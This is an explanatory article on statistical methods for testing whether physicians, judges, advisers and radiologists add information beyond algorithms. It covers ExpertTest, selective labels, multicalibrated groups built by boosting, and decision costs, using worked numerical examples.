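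Suppose 200 patients match on all nine inputs, and physicians toss a coin to decide whom to admit. They admit 100 and send 100 home. In each group, 30 patients have a bleed that a specialist would treat on seeing it. All 30 in the admitted group get a procedure. Of the 30 at home, ten die or return with bleeding within 30 days, and the other 20 recover on their own.

| | Patients | Bleeds a specialist would treat | Recorded adverse outcomes | Recorded risk |
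|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| Discharged | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10% |

The coin flips contained no information about the patients, yet the recorded risk is three times as high among those admitted (30% versus 10%). In a pair with one admitted and one discharged patient, only the admitted patient has a recorded adverse outcome 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), and only the discharged patient does 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). The physicians therefore appear to be right in 79% of loss-changing pairs. With 44 such pairs, ExpertTest would reject more than 99 times in 100. The rejection would be statistically correct, since decisions and recorded outcomes are related, but it would be a mistake to attribute that relationship to the physicians' insight.

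Alur and colleagues argue that two facts substantially reduce this problem. Emergency physicians at these hospitals make the initial decision to admit, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure. The researchers could also see whether discharged patients came back.

The separation of roles prevents emergency physicians from making their own admissions look right by ordering procedures, but it does not help with the coin-tossing physicians. Even if a separate specialist made every treatment decision in that example, the test would still reject, because the specialist would not see the patients who went home. Counting readmissions helps more, since it picks up discharged patients whose bleeding resumes. How much it helps depends on what share of the treatable bleeds among discharged patients it detects, which Alur and colleagues do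 not estimate.

In the example, ten of the 30 treatable bleeds among discharged patients are noticed, and physicians who decided by coin toss would appear right in 42 or more of 44 pairs about three times in 1,000. If 15 were noticed, the physicians would appear right in 71% of pairs, and a result as extreme as the study's would be even rarer. If only two were noticed, they would appear right in 95% of pairs, which is what the study found. Treatment in hospital could therefore easily lead the test to reject the hypothesis that physicians add no information. But to explain the whole result, nearly all the treatable bleeds among discharged patients would have to clear up without anyone noticing.

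Hospital care can also prevent an adverse outcome. A man who would have bled again at home may get drugs and a transfusion on the ward and never need a procedure. The study then counts his admission as an error, which makes the physicians look worse than they are. This offsets some of the bias in their favor, but the published results don't show how much.

### Readmissions to other hospitals

The researchers could see only readmissions within the same health system. That system is the dominant network in its region, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have gone to another hospital for bleeding. The study would wrongly count those patients as having done well.

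Each missed readmission makes a discharge look safer than it was. In the 42 pairs that favor the physicians, the admitted patient had an adverse outcome and the discharged patient had none on record. If the discharged patient also had one, at another hospital, the pair should have been a tie. When the admitted patient did well, a missed readmission means the pair is counted as a tie when it should count against the physicians.

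Missed readmissions are unlikely to explain the result alone. The test would stop rejecting the null hypothesis only with about 27 hidden errors, which would change the tally from 42–2 to 42–29. Physicians sent home only about 500 patients in the whole study, and roughly 15 of them had a recorded adverse outcome. To account for 27 errors, other hospitals would have had to readmit more of these patients than the region's dominant network did.

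Unrecorded outcomes could more easily explain the result in combination with the effect of treatment. If a third of the ten adverse outcomes among the discharged patients in the coin-tossing example went unrecorded, the physicians would appear right in 86% of loss-changing pairs. They would then appear right in at least 42 of 44 pairs about one time in 25. These rates are invented, but two moderate biases in the same direction could come fairly close to the real result without any expertise.

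Researchers could check both explanations with more data. Insurance claims would reveal readmissions to other hospitals, at least for insured patients. Later outpatient endoscopies would show how many discharged patients had a lesion that a specialist would have treated in hospital.

### Selective labels

Nobody can observe whether a discharged patient would have had a procedure if admitted. This is a partial case of *selective labels*, outcomes that researchers can observe only when the human decided one way. In the standard example, a judge deciding bail releases or detains a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court.

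ExpertTest could not work on such data, because every loss-changing pair would contain a detained defendant whose outcome is unknown. Giving detained defendants the same failure rate as released defendants with the same features would not solve the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this leaves out anything outside the record that led the judge to detain them. It would also make the test circular, because it assumes the null hypothesis that the two groups have equal risk.

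Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) worked around the problem using data from New York City, where courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom eight fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 90 of 100, of whom 11 fail to appear. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more, those ten account for the three extra failures, so their risk is 30%. Nobody could have calculated that from the strict judge's cases alone. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

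They then compared the judges with an algorithm trained on the outcomes of released defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could reduce crime (mostly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

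Even an algorithm trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did. It reproduces their usual response to the recorded facts and leaves out their departures from it. Those departures therefore seem to have contained more noise than useful private information, at least on average.

A hospital could use the same design to measure how often admission creates an adverse outcome. Suppose patients see either a cautious or a bold emergency physician more or less at random, depending on who is on duty. The cautious physicians admit 90 of every 100 patients, and the bold ones admit 80. If the cautious physicians' patients have 42 recorded adverse outcomes per 100 and the bold physicians' patients have 40, the ten extra admissions have produced two extra adverse outcomes among patients who were initially no sicker. If both groups have 40, admission probably isn't creating adverse outcomes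 on balance, and the physicians' apparent insight becomes more credible.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022) used differences between shifts in a study of how emergency physicians test for heart attacks. The labels are selective here too, because physicians find a blocked artery only if they test for one. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with physicians' testing decisions. Physicians tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, who seldom benefited, and left many high-risk patients untested. Many of those untested patients went on to have serious heart problems or die, which suggests the physicians did not have good private reasons to think they were safe. Comparing shifts on which physicians tested more or fewer patients confirmed both kinds of error.

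These comparisons still assume that the researcher knows what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows for unknown preferences and private information in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A judge with accurate beliefs releases defendants below some level of risk and detains those above it, so the failure rate among released defendants cannot exceed that level, and the rate detained defendants would have had if released cannot be below it.

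For example, suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed earlier hearings, and 30% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some defendants who have never missed a hearing, and comparison with more lenient judges shows that at most 15% of them would have failed to appear. No private information could justify both choices, unless the judge cares more about a failure by one group than by the other. Using the method therefore requires assuming that some recorded characteristics affect risk without affecting how much the judge minds an error.

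Bail in New York suits such a test because the judges' task is fairly narrow. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes judges there as deciding on release by predicting whether defendants will fail to appear. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, though a judge who makes such mistakes may still have private information.

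*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models emergency care decisions and patient outcomes together. It uses data from about 425,000 visits to a Boston hospital, whose records show whether admitted patients died there but not what happened to patients sent home from the emergency department. In the model, the features determine only part of a patient's risk. The physician also perceives the rest, and admits the patient if the total risk exceeds a threshold. On simulated data that followed these assumptions, the model predicted risk better than methods that ignored the missing outcomes. On the hospital data, it estimated that physicians sent women to intensive care once their risk of death passed 5.1%, compared with 4.5% for men.

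However, this model cannot replace ExpertTest. When a physician admits one of two patients with the same features and discharges the other, the model assumes that the admitted patient had the higher risk. A physician who decided by coin toss would therefore appear well informed.

### College advisers, who try to change the outcome

Physicians' admission decisions can affect patients' outcomes, which complicates the test for expertise. The college advisers in *Discretion in the Loop* were there specifically to affect students' outcomes. Five advisers at Georgia State University took part in a randomized trial of algorithm-assisted advising, which found that students in the program earned better grades and were more likely to graduate. *Discretion in the Loop* later examined whether the advisers had contributed something that an algorithm could not.

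After each meeting, advisers recorded which of 20 actions they had taken, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counseling. The researchers analyzed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They paired students who had similar characteristics at enrollment and swapped the advisers' actions between them. They left race out of the matching because the university's warning systems do not use it.

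A physician who predicts well admits the patients who turn out to need admission, but a helpful adviser may spend the most time on students who then do badly. The researchers therefore tested whether actions were associated with worse outcomes as well as better ones.

Five of the 20 actions were related to students' outcomes after a correction for the number of tests. Four predicted whether a student's grade average for the term would reach 3.5, and one predicted whether the student would return the next term. Three of the five, including telling a student to schedule an appointment, were associated with worse outcomes.

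The advisers' notes suggest that this result arose because they had noticed students in trouble, rather than because appointments do harm. Of the 166 reasons that the researchers found for this action, 109 concerned students who were not engaging, such as those who had missed an earlier appointment. Another of the five actions, recommending a schedule, predicted that a student would return. But according to the notes, students who already planned to come back often asked for help with their schedules, so this link may be little evidence of the advisers' judgment.

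The study defines an action as *expertly targeted* if it helps the student, the adviser chooses it because of something the algorithm does not know, and it helps this student more because of that fact. In one case, an adviser found courses in nearby buildings for a student whose health condition made walking difficult.

The researchers prove that no amount of data on features, actions and outcomes can establish that advisers expertly target their actions. An action can be related to an outcome because it changes the outcome, because something unrecorded influences both, or for both reasons, and all three can produce identical data. The five significant actions made up 67% of the actions advisers took. The study calls these "potentially" expertly targeted, so 67% is not an estimate of the share that actually were.

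Physicians' notes could help explain the bleeding study's main result. That result depends on 44 loss-changing pairs, so someone would need to read only 88 charts. The case for expertise would be stronger if physicians often wrote that the admitted patient took a blood thinner or looked unwell, and weaker if they mostly wrote that the discharged patient had asked to go home.

### Differences between hospitals, years and physicians

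The advising study did not pair students from different semesters, but Alur and colleagues pooled patients from three hospitals over five years. If hospitals differ in both how readily they admit patients and how often their patients have adverse outcomes, pooling can create a link between admission and outcomes that does not exist at any one hospital.

In this invented example, all 200 patients match on the nine inputs. Hospital A's patients are sicker in ways the inputs don't measure, and it admits more of them. Neither hospital's physicians can tell their own patients apart.

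| | Admitted | Adverse outcomes among them | Discharged | Adverse outcomes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 60 | 6 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Both | 150 | 42 (28%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

Admitted and discharged patients have the same risk within each hospital, but in the pooled data admitted patients have almost twice the risk of discharged ones. If an analyst paired these patients while ignoring hospital, the physicians would appear right in 67% of loss-changing pairs. An algorithm could do as well if it were given each patient's hospital.

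Pooling can also hide real expertise, as it would if Hospital A were short of beds and had to send more of its sicker patients home. Changes over time can either hide expertise or exaggerate it. For example, if both admissions and urgent procedures became less common between 2014 and 2018, pairs from different years would make the physicians look better informed than they were.

Differences between physicians matter less. Some physicians can be more cautious than others without distorting the result, as long as patients reach them at random. The result can be distorted if, for example, the most cautious physicians work at night and the sickest patients also arrive then.

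Differences as large as those between Hospitals A and B would produce 42 or more correct pairs out of 44 only about six times in a million, so pooling is a weak explanation by itself. It is also the easiest to eliminate, because the analyst can restrict pairs to patients who came to the same hospital in the same year, which is equivalent to adding the hospital and the year to X. This would divide the 3,617 patients into 15 groups averaging about 240. There would be fewer exact matches, but the original test had 1,543 exactly matched pairs, so losing some would be acceptable.

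### Facts in the record but not in X

The physicians may also have relied on recorded facts outside the nine inputs, such as old hemoglobin results. ExpertTest's rejection would then have been correct, but a better algorithm could have used the same facts.

The same objection applies to the advising study. Except for the current semester, its features describe students at the time they enrolled. An adviser who warned a student because of last term's poor grades would seem to have outside information, even though the university had those grades on file.

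An analyst can add recorded facts to X one at a time and repeat the test, perhaps starting with anticoagulant use. If the physicians' advantage shrank once patients also matched on recorded anticoagulant use, part of their apparent insight would be available to any algorithm that received the medication list. If it did not shrink, the physicians would have been relying on something else, or on prescriptions missing from the list. Each added fact makes exact matches rarer, so this approach works for a few well-chosen facts but not for a whole medical record.

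### Clinical judgment hidden in the features

Adding more of the record to X can also cause the opposite error, because some of the record results from the physician's judgment. In the earlier example, physicians admitted 60 of 100 matching patients, including nine of the ten who had adverse outcomes. If the physicians had ordered blood for a possible transfusion for each of those 60 and for nobody else, and the analyst added that order to X, every matched pair would contain two admitted patients or two discharged ones. No swap would change the loss, so τ would be about one half.

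A hospital that then left the decision to an algorithm would lose the blood orders that had made its physicians look redundant.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in clinical AI generally. A model can score well by learning from tests and treatments that clinicians ordered because they already suspected something. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models received only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

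An early version of a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after researchers excluded the predictions that followed the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. The drop was smaller for an updated version, where a similar restriction lowered the AUC from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

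Researchers usually check that a model does not use information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. That check would not catch this problem, because the clinician's order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. Yang and colleagues recommend deciding at what stage of care the hospital will use the model, then testing it on the information that exists at that stage. They note that removing the orders is not enough, since a worried clinician may also have a patient's blood pressure measured more often.

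The Glasgow-Blatchford score's inputs are mostly vital signs, blood results and the patient's history, so they probably reflect little of the physicians' judgment. They may reflect some, because a physician who examines a patient carefully may find melena that another would miss. Any judgment in the inputs would make it harder for ExpertTest to detect expertise, so it cannot explain why the test rejected the null hypothesis.

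The danger is greater when a hospital tests its physicians against a model that uses the full record. The hospital could run the test twice, first with everything in the record at the time of the decision, then with only what was there before a physician saw the patient. If the physicians add information only in the second test, some of the model's information probably comes from them.

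## For which patients does the physician's judgement add information?

ExpertTest gives one result for all patients together. If it rejects the null hypothesis, a hospital learns that its physicians add information about some patients, but it doesn't learn which patients those are. If it could identify them, it could leave the others to an algorithm. Suppose the physicians at one hospital are very good at sorting medium-risk patients and add nothing about anyone else, while those at another add a little about everyone. Both hospitals could get the same small p-value, but the first could safely automate far more of its decisions.

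One remedy is to look separately at each group of patients who match on all nine inputs. In 2024, Alur and colleagues tried this with a random 80% of the patients in the bleeding study (2,893 of 3,617) and set the other 724 aside for later checks. The 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, with an average of just over four patients each.

In a group of four, even a perfect result proves little. If two patients have an adverse outcome, a physician who admits two at random will pick exactly those two one time in six. Testing 669 groups can also produce false findings, since as many as 33 could look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00007. In an exact test, a group needs at least 17 patients to reach that threshold, and a group of 17 reaches it only if about half have an adverse outcome and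 the physician admits exactly those patients.

Grouping patients by total score gives larger groups, because there are only 24 possible scores. Physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes at most scores, including those from 6 to 11 and those just either side of the guideline cut-off. But like ExpertTest on total scores, this shows only that physicians improve on one particular formula. Alur and colleagues therefore looked for groups that were large enough to test but that a whole class of algorithms could do little to sort further.

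### Indistinguishable groups

The analyst first chooses a class of algorithms that the hospital could realistically use, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain design. A group of patients, S, is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities, here the algorithm's forecast and the outcome, rise and fall together. The condition X ∈ S limits the calculation to patients in the group, and α (alpha) is a small number, ideally close to zero. This α is unrelated to the significance threshold α used earlier.

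If an algorithm's output is only yes or no, its covariance with the outcome is the share of the group it flags multiplied by the difference between the flagged patients' risk and the whole group's risk. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an adverse outcome and an algorithm flags 50 patients. If 21 of those 50 have an adverse outcome, their risk is 42% and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If 30 of them do, their risk is 60% and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. With α set at 0.01, the first result is consistent with an indistinguishable group, but the second is not, because the algorithm separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones well.

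Patients who match on all nine inputs are indistinguishable to any class of algorithms that uses only those inputs. If the class contains only the Glasgow-Blatchford score, patients with the same total are also indistinguishable. For classes between these extremes, a group of indistinguishable patients may include people with quite different inputs, such as a young man who fainted and an older woman with a low hemoglobin.

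Patients in the same group may differ in risk. If risk depends on a combination of five inputs, and every algorithm in the class can use only three, high-risk and low-risk patients may be grouped together. A physician who tells them apart may know something outside the record, or may use the record in a more complicated way than the class allows. Alur and colleagues accept either explanation, because they want to know whether physicians improve on the algorithms that a hospital could actually use. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than ExpertTest's that physicians know something outside the record, but more useful for deciding who should see which patients.

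### How boosting finds the groups

A division of all patients into indistinguishable groups is called a *multicalibrated partition*, after calibration. A model is calibrated if 30% of the patients to whom it gives a risk of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk it gives. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a weak requirement. In the bleeding study, a model that gave every patient a risk of 42% would meet it.

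A calibrated model can also underestimate risk for one subgroup and overestimate it for another. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the 50 women might have a true risk of 40% and the 50 men 20%. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against this kind of discrimination. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. Later researchers extended the idea from subgroups to a class of algorithms. Patients who share a predicted risk then form an indistinguishable group, meaning that no algorithm in the class can find a useful pattern in which of them have the outcome.

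*Boosting* means building an accurate model out of many simple ones. Globus-Harris and colleagues use it to find a multicalibrated partition in a short loop:

1. Give every patient a predicted risk, rounded to one of a few levels, such as tenths. Patients with the same prediction form a group.
2. In each group, find the algorithm in the class that predicts those patients' outcomes with the lowest squared error.
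3. Replace the group's predictions with that algorithm's, round them, and regroup the patients.
4. Repeat until no algorithm improves the predictions in any group.

Suppose 100 patients start with a predicted risk of 40%. An algorithm splits them into 50 with a fast pulse, whose risk is 60%, and 50 others, whose risk is 20%. The first 50 join the patients already predicted at 60%, and the rest join those at 20%. Each round lowers the overall squared error, so the loop eventually stops. At that point, no algorithm in the class can do noticeably better within a group than predicting the same risk for everyone.

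### How much the expert adds within a group

Within each group, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line, γ + βŶ, that predicts the outcome from the expert decision alone. If the decision is yes or no, this simply gives one risk to everyone the physician admitted and another to everyone the physician sent home. Their main theorem compares the line with any algorithm f in the class. In every group k,

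E_k[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

where E_k is the average over patients in the group and γ and β take their best-fitting values. The line's mean squared error is lower than the algorithm's by at least four times the squared covariance between decision and outcome, give or take a margin of 2α. If the physician's decisions are unrelated to outcomes in some group, β is zero there and the line ignores them.

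The proof compares both forecasts with the simplest possible one, which gives everyone the group's average risk. That forecast has a mean squared error of Var(Y), the variance of the outcome in the group. The algorithm's error is

Var(Y) − 2 Cov(f(X), Y) + Var(f(X)) + (average of Y − average of f(X))²

The last two terms cannot be negative, and the covariance is at most α, so the algorithm can beat the average by at most 2α.

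The line's mean squared error is lower than the average's by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ), a standard result about regression. Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, so it is never more than 1/2 away from the midpoint and its variance is at most 1/4. Dividing by that variance multiplies the squared covariance by at least 4, which is where the 4 comes from.

In the earlier example of 100 matching patients, physicians admitted 60 and caught nine of the ten adverse outcomes. The covariance between admission and adverse outcome is therefore 0.09 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03. Because the patients' features are identical, α is zero, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036. The actual improvement is 0.03² / 0.24 = 0.00375.

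In larger groups α is not zero, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² is larger than 2α. This condition is hard to meet in the bleeding study. Physicians admitted nearly everyone, so the covariance between admission and adverse outcome is only about 0.055 across all patients. In a group with that covariance, α would have to be below 0.006. If α were only just below 0.006, the algorithm might lower the group's mean squared error by as little as 0.00015, far too little to detect in a few thousand patients.

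Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to verify the condition from data. They also note that more than one partition can be multicalibrated, and that their theory does not help an analyst choose among them. In practice, they use the theory to pick sensible groups, then test on new patients whether physicians' decisions are informative in each group. That test is valid even if patients within a group are not quite indistinguishable to the algorithms in the class, although one of those algorithms might then supply some of the information that physicians add.

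### Seven groups of bleeding patients

For the bleeding data, Alur and colleagues chose the class of all regression trees with a depth of three or less. A regression tree predicts a patient's risk from the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether hemoglobin is below 10. A tree of depth three uses at most three questions for any one patient. The researchers gave the trees the nine inputs and the total Glasgow-Blatchford score, so if the trees cannot separate the patients in a group by risk, neither can the score.

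The boosting loop produced seven groups from the 2,893 patients, with predictions rounded to tenths and groups of fewer than 50 patients left alone. Among the 724 patients set aside, physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes in some of the groups, most of all in the fourth, which contained about 14% of patients. In the highest-risk group, where the model predicted a risk of at least 90%, physicians had admitted everyone, so their decisions could not help to identify who was at higher risk.

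Adding the physician's decision improved predictions only slightly across all 724 patients. Giving each patient the average risk of their group produced a mean squared error of 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.128 to 0.161). Adding the physician's decision lowered it to 0.1362 (0.121 to 0.154), which Alur and colleagues do not regard as a significant improvement. A confidence interval for the difference would have been more informative than two overlapping intervals, because a patient who is hard to predict raises both errors. Either way, the improvement is small compared with that from the groups. Predicting the overall risk of 42% for everyone would give an error of about 0.244, so the groups reduce the error by 0.10 and the physicians' decisions reduce it by another 0.008.

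This is consistent with ExpertTest's result on the same data. The tiny p-value is strong evidence that physicians add some information, but it does not measure how much. Physicians admitted 86% of patients, and learning that a patient was admitted barely changes the predicted risk.

### Two policies

For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the physician decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues evaluated all of them on the 724 patients and discarded any that another policy matched or beat on sensitivity, false positives and the share of decisions automated. They highlight two of the remaining policies. The false positive rate in the table is the share of patients without an adverse outcome whom the policy admits.

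| | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups left to physicians | All except the highest-risk group | Only the fourth group |
| Decisions automated | 7.6% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| False positive rate | 77.0% | 53.6% |

The cautious policy automatically admits everyone in the highest-risk group. Physicians had admitted all of these patients, so the policy changes no decisions and has the same error rates as the physicians. It would relieve them of about 55 of 724 decisions. Alur and colleagues see its main benefit as safety, because the highest-risk patients would always get immediate attention.

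If 42% of the 724 patients had an adverse outcome, as in the full study, the ambitious policy would avoid about 98 needless admissions but miss about eight adverse outcomes instead of one. Its sensitivity is below the guidelines' 99%. With so few missed outcomes, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 95% to just under 99%. Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real triage.

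Even these figures probably overstate how well the policies work. The researchers compared 2,187 policies and reported their results on the same patients, so some policies will have ranked highly partly by luck. A hospital would need to test its chosen policy on new patients.

A much simpler policy is to admit everyone who scores above 2 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, with no physician involved. In the full dataset, this had a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 57%. The ambitious policy does slightly better on both, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis therefore does not show that sending the fourth group to physicians works better than changing the cut-off for everyone.

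### Why some patients would still go to the wrong decision-maker

A policy of this kind assigns patients by their recorded features, but a physician may be worth consulting because of information that nobody recorded. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that if the human uses such information, a policy that uses only the recorded features cannot in general do as well as one that also uses the unrecorded information.

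For example, suppose an algorithm is correct for 70% of the patients in some group. One in five patients in the group takes a blood thinner that is not in the record. Physicians are correct for 95% of those patients and 60% of the others, or 67% overall. A rule based on the record would leave the whole group to the algorithm and be correct 70% of the time. Sending only the patients on blood thinners to a physician would raise that to 75%, but the hospital cannot identify them without asking them.

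The groups therefore show where physicians help on average. A group in which physicians do no better than the algorithm may still contain patients who need a physician's judgement, and dividing the group further by the same features would not identify those patients.

Nalisnick and colleagues find that hidden information causes no such difficulty if the hospital combines the physician's judgment with the algorithm's instead of choosing between them. Alur and colleagues' regression combines them, since it uses the physician's decision for every patient in a group. But a physician then has to see every patient, so the hospital saves no staff time.

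### X-rays on which all the algorithms agreed

Alur and colleagues also applied their method to the diagnosis of *atelectasis*, the partial or complete collapse of a lung, from chest X-rays. The data came from *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), which compared eight algorithms from a public competition with three radiologists. The correct answer for each patient was the majority vote of five other radiologists. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with that vote, the algorithms averaged 0.59 for atelectasis and the radiologists 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance.

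Alur and colleagues did not need boosting because the class had only eight algorithms. They grouped the images by the algorithms' yes-or-no outputs. All eight outputs were yes for 148 of the 500 images (29.6%). These outputs therefore cannot distinguish between patients within the group, and α is exactly zero. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not.

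| | Atelectasis correctly identified (of 106) | Atelectasis correctly ruled out (of 42) | Correct overall (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists caught some of the algorithms' false alarms, but they also missed real cases. Two of them classified one more image correctly than the algorithms did, and the third classified fewer correctly. Their answers were still informative. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of patients had atelectasis, compared with 49% when the answer was no. Using these two risks instead of the group's average of 72% lowers the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. About half the patients this radiologist cleared did have atelectasis, so a hospital should not let the radiologist simply overrule the algorithms, but it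 might treat those cases as uncertain and order another test.

The radiologists saw only the same images as the algorithms, so the information they added came from their skill at reading X-rays. A better algorithm could in principle learn that skill. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists could contribute, because in practice a radiologist might also know the patient's history or be able to examine the patient.

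Two features of the study may exaggerate the radiologists' contribution. First, Alur and colleagues used only the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the 42 false alarms from the real cases. However, radiologists still added information in the study by Shah, Mandal and Azhar, which did use a model's probabilities. Second, radiologists also supplied the answers treated as correct, so if they share habits that the algorithms have not learned, those habits would look like skill even where they lead to errors.

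Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, avoided the second problem by using blood tests for heart trouble as the outcome. They compared five image models with radiologists' routine reports. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. But the radiologists may have known why each patient needed an X-ray, so this result could reflect private information as well as skill.

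In another of Alur and colleagues' experiments, people clearly had information that the algorithms lacked. Participants looked at photographs of teams who had tried an "escape room" puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. A boosted model built from trees up to five levels deep was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. The participants' guesses still helped to predict success within each of the three groups into which the model sorted the photographs.

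The physicians may have noticed something that the 33 facts left out, or they may have combined those facts in ways that a shallow tree cannot. Repeating the analysis with more data and richer classes of algorithms could help show which. Richer algorithms should capture more of what the physicians inferred from the recorded facts, so any advantage that remains is more likely to come from information that was not recorded.

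## When does added information change the right decision?

ExpertTest's p-value and the mean squared error within a group both describe how well physicians' decisions help to predict outcomes. But a better prediction does not always change what a hospital does. A physician may know something that lowers a patient's estimated risk from 40% to 30%. If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 5%, it will admit this patient either way. Shah and colleagues argue that tests for added information measure the wrong thing, because a hospital should care whether the information would change its decision.

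### Pricing a missed case

Take the 100 patients with identical features again. Their overall risk is 40%, but it is 46% for those the physician admits and 12% for those the physician sends home. Suppose a needless admission costs one unit, a missed case (a patient who goes home and has an adverse outcome) costs R units, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with risk p, admission costs 1 − p on average and discharge costs Rp. Admission is therefore cheaper when Rp > 1 − p, or

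p > 1/(1 + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

At R = 5, a hospital that has only the features should admit all 100 patients, since their 40% risk is above the 17% threshold. It then makes 60 needless admissions, for a loss of 60. If it follows the physician instead, it makes 45 needless admissions and misses two cases, for a loss of 45 + 2 × 5 = 55. The physician's information reduces the loss by five because the 17 patients sent home have a risk below the threshold.

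At R = 10, the threshold falls to 9%, and even the patients the physician would send home have a risk above it, so the hospital should admit everyone. At R = 1, both groups' risks are below the threshold, and the right choice is to send everyone home. The physician's decision has value only if the threshold lies between the risk for patients the physician would send home (2/17) and the risk for those the physician would admit (38/83), which requires R to be between about 1.2 and 7.5.

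| R | Threshold | Lowest cost without the physician | Cost of following the physician | Value of the physician's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 47 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| 5 | 17% | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 10 | 9% | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| 50 | 2% | 60 | 145 | 0 |

The physician has the same amount of information in every row. Using the physician's decision lowers the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.224 for every value of R. The decision is most valuable at R = 1.5, where the threshold equals the group's overall risk and a hospital without the physician would do equally well by admitting everyone or sending everyone home.

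The value of the physician's information also depends on the hospital's options. At R = 10, the information is worthless if the hospital can only admit or discharge. That changes if the hospital opens an observation unit where a night costs 0.4 units and staff catch 90% of adverse outcomes in time. A patient with risk p then costs 0.4 + p on average in the unit. Observation has the lowest cost for patients with a 12% risk, but not for those with a 40% or 46% risk. The hospital can now admit the 83 patients whom the physician would admit and observe the other 17, which lowers the total cost from 60 to about 54.

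### What a demand for 99% sensitivity implies

Hospitals rarely state a value for R, but their safety standards imply limits on it. Laine and colleagues write that the goal would be to miss nobody, but they settled on a sensitivity of 99% because it allows more patients to go home. In their example of 250 patients, discharging those who score 0 or 1 avoids 50 needless admissions and misses one case. This policy is better than admitting everyone only if R is below 50. The 51 patients sent home have an average risk of about 2%, which is the threshold for R = 50.

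The guideline also describes the aim as finding patients with a risk of at most 1%, which corresponds to an R of 99. This differs from a sensitivity standard, because sensitivity compares missed cases with all patients who need treatment, while risk compares them with all patients sent home. The guideline's example meets the sensitivity standard but not the risk standard.

A sensitivity target alone does not determine R. If only 100 of 1,000 patients needed treatment, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity would avoid 300 needless admissions for each missed case. It would be better than admitting everyone whenever R is below 300.

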